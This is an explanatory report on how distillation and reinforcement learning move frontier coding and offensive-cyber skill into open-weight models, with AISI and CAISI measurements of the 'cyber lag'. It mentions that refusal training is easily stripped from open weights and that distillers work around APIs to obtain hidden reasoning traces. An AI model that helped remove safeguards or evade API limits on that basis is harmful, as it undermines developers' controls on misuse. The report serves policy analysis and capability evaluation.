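# Distillation of frontier coding and reasoning skill into open-weight models, and its effect on the cyber lag

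## What distillation, reinforcement learning and the cyber lag are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities.

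The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, keeps the weights on its own servers or on licensed clouds. Customers use the model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back at a price per token. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and from then on anyone can download, run and modify the model.

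Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about misuse. The developer of a closed model can run system-level safeguards, meaning classifiers that screen requests, monitoring and account bans, but these aren't part of the weights. Refusal training changes the weights themselves so that the model declines harmful requests. However, people who have the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute has tracked the cyber skill of leading models since 2023, and closed models have been ahead throughout.

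The cyber lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of cyber skill and an open-weight model matching it. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. It used short tasks that each test a single skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack.

The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and repair flaws in their own software before the same skill circulates without safeguards. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people already know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI. Much of the defenders' work is slow. Software makers must triage reports, write patches and distribute them, and administrators must install the patches while keeping their systems running. According to an article in Lawfare, AI has so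 far eased the discovery of flaws much more than the writing of patches, so each month cut from the lag leaves a month less for the slowest part of the job. The article also notes that holding back a strong model to create such a buffer holds back its benefits. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that open-weight progress has made the whole debate about restricting closed models irrelevant. AISI's figure suggests that the lag is short but still exists.

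### Distillation in 2015 and now

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a Google paper on compressing large models into ones small enough to deploy. The paper builds on the fact that the probabilities a good classifier gives to wrong answers carry information that a plain label leaves out. For example, a model that recognises a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but that is still many times the probability it gives "carrot".

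So they ran the teacher on each training example, recorded its probability for every possible answer, and trained the student to reproduce the whole list. Because the probabilities of wrong answers are often minute, they first flattened the list with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $i$, its softened probability is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

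and a higher $T$ brings the small values up to where the student can learn from them. On a standard test of handwritten digits the teacher made 67 errors and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same smaller network, trained also to match the teacher's softened probabilities, made 74. In a stranger experiment Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number in the student (its built-in bias against answering "3"), it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

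Text needs one such list per token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the text before it, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for those of the student, whose weights are $\theta$. Probability matching then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they agree:

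$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta) = \sum_t \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Someone who has only the teacher's text cannot compute it, and uses supervised fine-tuning instead, further training in which a model learns to predict example answers token by token. The objective is minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the student gives to the teacher's tokens:

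$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that $L_{\text{match}}$ becomes $L_{\text{text}}$ when the teacher's list assigns probability 1 to the output token and 0 to all others.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the next token in a line of code is a comparison sign. The teacher gives 0.70 to `<`, 0.25 to `<=` and 0.05 to `!=`, and the student gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The KL divergence at this position is about 0.20, and reducing it moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With text alone, the student is trained only on the sign the teacher happened to write, say `<`. The loss is $-\ln 0.40$, about 0.92, and reducing it pushes the student's probability for `<` towards 1, although the teacher gave `<=` a probability of 0.25. These errors cancel over many samples,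 because the average text loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant (here 0.75) that does not depend on the student. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells model-training tools, also says that sampled text leads to the same objective. But long answers seldom repeat the same context, so the student usually gets one token per context, whereas probability matching would give it the teacher's probabilities for all the candidates.

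In practice, it is less clear than the algebra might suggest how much a student loses by training on the teacher's outputs instead of its word probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared the two methods on machine translation. For each sentence, they used only the teacher translation that a search procedure scored highest. In German-to-English, that translation had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Yet when translating English into German, students trained on these single translations did better than students trained to match word probabilities. From Thai into English, they did about as well.

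Most people today use "distillation" to mean training on text. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, describes it in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* as a kind of synthetic data. A developer takes outputs from a stronger model (the teacher), usually through an API, and trains its own model (the student) to predict them. The developer first collects prompts, such as bug reports with the code they concern, then sends them to the teacher and pays for the replies. It discards poor replies, such as bug fixes that fail their tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. During fine-tuning, the loss counts only the tokens of the reply, not those of the prompt (*SODA*, 2026). In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that such datasets contain around a million prompts, and that good prompts are now often harder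 to get than good replies.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but closed developers' terms of service have long forbidden using their models' output to train a competing model. Distillation that breaks the teacher's terms is called unauthorised distillation. Companies also call it a "distillation attack", and the US government calls it "adversarial distillation". A student model can later become the teacher for another model, and a chain of such distillations is called a distillation cascade. Someone who trains a model late in a cascade may never have sent a request to the closed model whose text started it.

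### Why an API usually permits only fine-tuning on text

Probability matching needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and vocabularies commonly contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, users can get probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and support for such options differs for newer reasoning models. In July 2025 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on its cloud, listed the option as unsupported for the reasoning models.

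Scores for twenty tokens per position still give a distiller some useful information. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) used only 16 per position in training, but they were the 16 that the student model found likeliest, and the teacher could score any token requested. An API that returns scores only for its own model's likeliest tokens, in text that model generated, provides much less information. *SODA* assumes that a distiller can get only text from models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

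Even the text that a closed model returns is incomplete. Current models write out their working before they answer, trying approaches and checking intermediate results. This text is called the reasoning trace. Open-weight reasoning models show it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that customers pay for these tokens but cannot see them through the API, and Anthropic's *Thinking* says that customers get at most a summary, written by a different model. This matters to a distiller because the trace contains the method, while the answer may contain only the result. Lambert thinks that replies without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on, and that developers who distil closed models get the tokens by working around the API's intended behaviour.

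### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A model can also improve without a teacher's text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a test suite can score the attempts.

A widely used version comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Earlier methods trained a separate network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the others on the same task. If the model makes $G$ attempts and attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

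$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a second model that had learned to grade answers. With verifiable rewards, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a checking program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.

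Take 8 attempts at a bug fix, of which 2 pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt one of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight numbers add up to zero. (Some software divides by a slightly larger standard deviation, with 7 in place of 8 in the denominator, and gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

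Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training therefore raises the probability of every token in the two fixes that passed and lowers the probability of every token in the six that failed, including any correct lines in them. To limit how far the model changes, the algorithm ignores the gain from pushing a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek's researchers drew 64 attempts per question, and their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

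Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always solves, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only 1 of the 8 fixes had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. If none had passed, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies these zero advantages as a limitation of GRPO on tasks that are much too hard or much too easy. This is why developers usually fine-tune a model on good examples, a step called a warm start, before reinforcement learning begins.

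### Where the teacher's part ends

Some methods combine a teacher with the student's own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token at that point. Training then makes the student more likely to produce tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to produce the others.

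Thinking Machines explains the appeal of on-policy distillation by comparing training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a beginner gets stuck. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your moves, and it can take much less GPU time than reinforcement learning. In figures from Alibaba's Qwen team that the post reproduces, a small model began at 55.0% on a mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

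The standard method needs a teacher that returns probabilities for text it did not write, in practice an open-weight model or one of the developer's own. Other methods avoid this requirement. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a matched comparison in which a student of 4 billion parameters averaged 15.6% on four sets of contest problems and its teacher 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student to 17.3%, and on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8%. A third method reached 45.9% without the probabilities, by using the teacher's text to draw up criteria for judging the student's attempts. The comparison covers only one small student on mathematics, and the winning method is the researchers' own. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that plain fine-tuning gets the most out of purchased text.

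A closed teacher helps less with reinforcement learning itself. Lambert points out in Interconnects that generating attempts takes most of the computing, and that the attempts have to come from the model being trained. A teacher can provide a warm start and perhaps some grading, but not the long run of trial and error that follows. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less than it did, because developers now get a larger share of final performance from reinforcement learning, though he expects distillation to help when a model enters a domain where others are far ahead. Offensive security could be such a domain.

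The shares of a model's skill that come from distillation and from reinforcement learning are hard to separate, because the effects of the two stages do not simply add up. A warm start that lifts a model's success rate on a task from zero to one in eight adds little to a test score, but without it reinforcement learning would have had no successful attempts at that task to learn from. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily express the effect of distillation in months, the unit that matters for the cyber lag. The open questions are which part of an open model's coding and security skill comes from a teacher, and whether the lag would be longer without it.

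## The measured gap: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models

The estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from a comparison AISI published in July 2026. The institute tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

One part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a compiled program does (reverse engineering), attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI chose these from a suite of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. There are 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in security, 19 for practitioners with three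 to ten years and 8 for experts with more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate. Because there are only 8 expert tasks, a model that always solves one more of them gains 12.5 percentage points at that level.

The other part used cyber ranges, chiefly one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in 4 subnets. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must map the network, exploit flaws and use stolen credentials to move between machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original evaluation gave models the tools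 of Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking software, and compacted the record of earlier work so that long runs could continue. In the July study, each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed.

The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company because it has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, and its designers built in a route to the database. Even so, no model had finished it before April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the first to do so were Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed 3 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed 2 of 10.

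### From scores to months

The closed models in AISI's matches are mostly from Anthropic's Claude family, in which Opus is a larger model than Sonnet.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
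| V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | At least 7 months |

The last row fits poorly within the headline range of 4 to 7 months. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models for cyber, so a closed model at V4-Pro's level had been available for seven months or longer. The range is best read as the lag of GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models.

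The matches on narrow tasks look fairly solid. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, and the same closed models remained closest when AISI used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag therefore comes from the later part of a single attack chain, although AISI saw broadly consistent results on its other ranges. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan, and it treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

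Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leans towards explaining the gap as a general weakness, suggesting in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong on the surface and still generalise less well than closed ones. Tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, are consistent with that. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did better on bounded technical tasks than on multi-stage attack scenarios or open-ended research on real software.

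In symbols, the lag at a level of skill $s$ is

$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

where the two dates are the releases of the first open-weight model and the first closed model at that level. Because models come out only every few months, the lag moves in jumps. Suppose GLM-5.2 had scored a little lower on the narrow tasks, too low to count as a match for Opus 4.6. The next Opus model down is from November, and the lag would have grown from four months to almost seven because of a small change in the score.

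The choice of $s$ matters as much. If $s$ is "completes The Last Ones at least once in ten runs", an open model caught up in about three months, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached that level in July 2026. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

*How far behind are open models?*, which applies this threshold method to general benchmarks, raises two more difficulties. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky score, and since testers usually run more closed models than open ones, luck tends to make the closed side's crossing date too early. It is also unclear which date a lag belongs to. DeepSeek's R1 crossed one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and that lag could be dated to either model's release. Similarly, AISI's four-month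 figure from June 2026 is how long open models took to match the skill of February's closed models. In June, nobody could yet measure how long they would take to match April's.

### Equal tokens, unequal prices

AISI gave all models the same number of tokens, but open models' tokens are much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

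Attackers budget in money rather than tokens, and V4-Pro could produce about 45 solutions for the price of one from Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help a model that succeeds occasionally but do little for one that always gets stuck at the same place. At equal cost, the lag on narrow tasks would therefore probably be shorter than AISI's figure, while the lag on the range might hardly change.

### Other estimates

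The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's cyber skill close to that of Opus 4.6, and so also implies a lag of about four months. To combine results from several benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

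$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the full table of results. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. This method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. However, it combines every kind of hacking into one number, so a model that is good at short tasks and poor at long ones gets an ability score in between.

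CAISI's scores also show that a short lag can coincide with a large difference in skill. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which breaking into a program reveals a secret string, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, GPT-5.5 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June, but in those four months closed models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

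Lyptus Research measured the lag in a third way, with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which its fitted success rate is 50%. The study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, ranging from terminal commands that take a few seconds to work that takes several hours, according to a summary titled *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of a little over three hours. Among models from 2024 onwards, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months, and GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was also 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Because this lag equals the doubling time, GLM-5's horizon was about half that of the best closed models at the same date.

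The token budget had a bigger effect than the lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. That is a factor of 3.4, or about 1.76 doublings, which equals ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling. Giving one side of a comparison a larger budget could therefore erase a lag of this size or double it. This makes AISI's check with larger budgets valuable, though it covered only the narrow tasks.

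It isn't clear whether cyber skill spreads faster or slower than skill in general. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the general lag six months, compared with four for cyber. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the opposite pattern. In spring 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index. On its cyber index, the best open model later trailed by 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The indexes combine different tests and the figures concern different models, so the disagreement may mean little, but it is a reason not to rely on a two-month difference in either direction.

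### Results from August to December 2026

When AISI published its study, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and the institute warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether one would. The first strong candidate was GLM-5.3. In late September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about such skills, but Nathan Lambert, who is much less alarmed by open models, likewise writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

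Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months is also based on GLM-5.3. CAISI had assessed the model by 17 September, so if Barry counts back from its release, closed models had reached the same level by mid-March at the latest, before Mythos Preview. Both judgements could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits than at the other skills in Epoch's index.

In December AISI returned to the question with three new ranges that are harder and have stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. The lag is therefore four months to the launch and five to the release of the weights, which is the date that matters for misuse without safeguards. The lag may be longer, because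 according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview could already have done as well on the new ranges, the skill took about seven months, from April to November, to reach open weights.

AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept pace even though Moonshot reported that it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The closed models' spring jumps thus took roughly as long to appear in open-weight models as the more ordinary progress before them.

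Closed models have since improved again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

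### Why the gap may have narrowed

The earlier figure of 6 to 10 months comes from AISI's internal evaluations of open models released between January and September 2025. That range overlaps with the new headline range of 4 to 7 months. But AISI cites the older figure when discussing the narrow tasks, where the new lags are 4 and 5 months. If that is the right comparison, the gap has narrowed more clearly than the headline ranges show. The narrowing would also be recent, since CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek's V3.1, especially in cyber.

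Part of any measured lag may come from the way people test open models. AISI did not tune its setup to them and thinks its results slightly underestimate their best performance. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open models trailed Opus at finding bugs in harder programs, but that a good harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work) closed most of the gap. According to eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026*, the researcher Tarun Koyalwar told the security conference that leading open models did nearly as well as closed ones under identical testing, and that many failures came from poor execution rather than missing knowledge. A harness can help with execution, and attackers have every reason to build one, so the lag they face may be shorter than the one AISI measured.

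These scores can't show how much of the narrowing is due to distillation. Open developers might have trained on more text from closed models, run more reinforcement learning or started from better base models. Closed developers also affect the measured lag, because it is counted from the date they release a model. If a company holds a model back for two months, the measured lag shrinks by up to two months without any change in the open models.

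In Iozzo's comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the best of the open models and matched Opus across the board. It has the same base model as GLM-5, so its improvement over GLM-5 must have come from post-training, the training done after the base model is built. Developers apply both distillation and reinforcement learning at that stage, and bug-finding scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

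## DeepSeek-R1 and the models trained on its outputs

DeepSeek came close to separating the two methods in its work on R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. It trained one copy of a small base model by reinforcement learning alone and another only on text it had generated while building R1, and published both sets of scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1. Nature published a version of the paper in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and its supplement adds the amounts of data, the costs and the comparison between the two copies.

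### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. It gave the model no example answers during this stage. The algorithm, GRPO, used 16 attempts at each question. Attempts earned a reward for correctness, which a program judged by comparing mathematical answers with the known result and running code against test cases. They earned a second reward, of equal weight, for putting their reasoning between the required markers. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

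R1-Zero could do without a warm start because V3-Base could already solve some of the problems. If a model succeeds 15.6% of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts at a problem fail is $0.844^{16}$, or about 7%, so most groups of attempts contain a success to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, the chance would be about 85%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true shares differ. DeepSeek's early runs on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. DeepSeek noticed that these models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, so a shortage of successes may not have been the only obstacle. DeepSeek also acknowledges that V3-Base's web training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, and how much R1 depended on OpenAI's models is disputed.

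R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages:

1. It collected R1-Zero's solutions to several thousand problems and kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators and DeepSeek's V3 rewrote them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results. This was the warm start.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
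3. It had the resulting model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, which combined automatic checks with models that grade helpfulness and harmlessness.

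DeepSeek says it added the warm start mainly to make the product more pleasant to use, but scores also rose on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks. R1-Zero solved 17.1% of these hard problems. The new model solved 23.2% after the warm start, 30.4% after the first round of reinforcement learning, 33.2% after the large round of fine-tuning and 34.4% at the end. Training V3-Base on a few thousand R1-Zero solutions that people had selected and tidied was thus enough for it to beat R1-Zero on this test.

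Developing R1 from V3-Base took 147,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. R1-Zero accounts for 101,000 of those hours, and creating the fine-tuning data for 5,000. The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3-Base, which was about $5.6 million.

### Six students

DeepSeek then reused the stage 3 data to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, without reinforcement learning. The dataset has 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Three-quarters of the samples are mathematics or code. People call the six models R1's students, but their reasoning samples came from the unfinished stage 2 model, and R1 itself was trained on the same dataset.

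| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, share of R1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671B) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 100% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 87% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 87% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 81% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 60% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 57% |
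| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 26% |

(B stands for billions of parameters. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%.)

The benefit of the same training text falls off quickly in the smaller models. Going from 32 to 14 billion parameters lowers the LiveCodeBench score by 4 points, going from 14 to 7 lowers it by more than 15, and going from 7 to 1.5 lowers it by another 21. The two smallest Qwen students also differ in more than size, because DeepSeek built them on versions specialised in mathematics, which may have hurt their coding. The quality of the base model matters as well, since the 70B Llama does no better than the 32B Qwen at mathematics or code. DeepSeek published no scores for the base models before training, so the table shows the level each student reached but not how much it improved.

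The distilled models' scores were still high for the time. The 7B student beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a closed model without a reasoning stage, by 37.6% to 32.9% on LiveCodeBench and 55.5% to 9.3% on AIME.

### One base model trained in two ways

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, again with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. This copy made over 5 million attempts in total, about as many as R1-Zero. The other copy was the 32B student, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned for two or three passes over the 804,745 samples.

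| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on R1 data alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 points |

The student outscored the reinforcement-learning copy on every test. The copy was a respectable model, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba. Even when the copy answered each AIME problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 60.0%, well below the student's score with single attempts.

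A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Much the same training raised V3-Base, which has about 20 times as many parameters, to 77.9% on AIME. The traces give a small model worked examples of methods it would seldom have found by itself. For a developer with a modest base model and access to a strong teacher's reasoning, fine-tuning on that reasoning is therefore a better and much cheaper first step than reinforcement learning.

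These results don't show that distillation can replace reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could produce the traces only because it had already run reinforcement learning on a large model, and no student matched R1's scores. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but thinks further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The experiment also didn't test fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which most developers now use and which DeepSeek expected to raise the students' scores substantially. The two runs differed in their questions and computing as well as their method, so the 17-point gap on LiveCodeBench is not a clean measure of the benefit of learning from a teacher.

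The choice of tests is a bigger limitation for the cyber lag. A contest problem fits on a page and has one short program as its answer. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real bugs in open-source software, R1 scored 49.2% and V3, which has the same base but no long reasoning stage, scored 42.0%. On LiveCodeBench they scored 65.9% and 36.2%, so R1's training helped much less with work on real software. DeepSeek reported no SWE-bench scores for the students. An attack on a network involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, which makes it even less like a contest problem than bug repair is.

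### OpenThoughts and the choice of teacher

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone train other models on its outputs. The model description reproduced by the software company Modular presents distillation as a use of the open release. R1 also showed its full reasoning trace, so other developers could learn from that text as well as from DeepSeek's methods. The AI researcher Huan Sun called R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and suggested that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on it.

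OpenThoughts, an academic project to build public training data for reasoning models, was one of the largest efforts to use R1's outputs. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to make such data, changing one step of the process at a time. In each experiment, they produced 31,600 questions with answers, fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. R1 wrote the answers in nearly all of the experiments, but near the end the team also tried two smaller teachers, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

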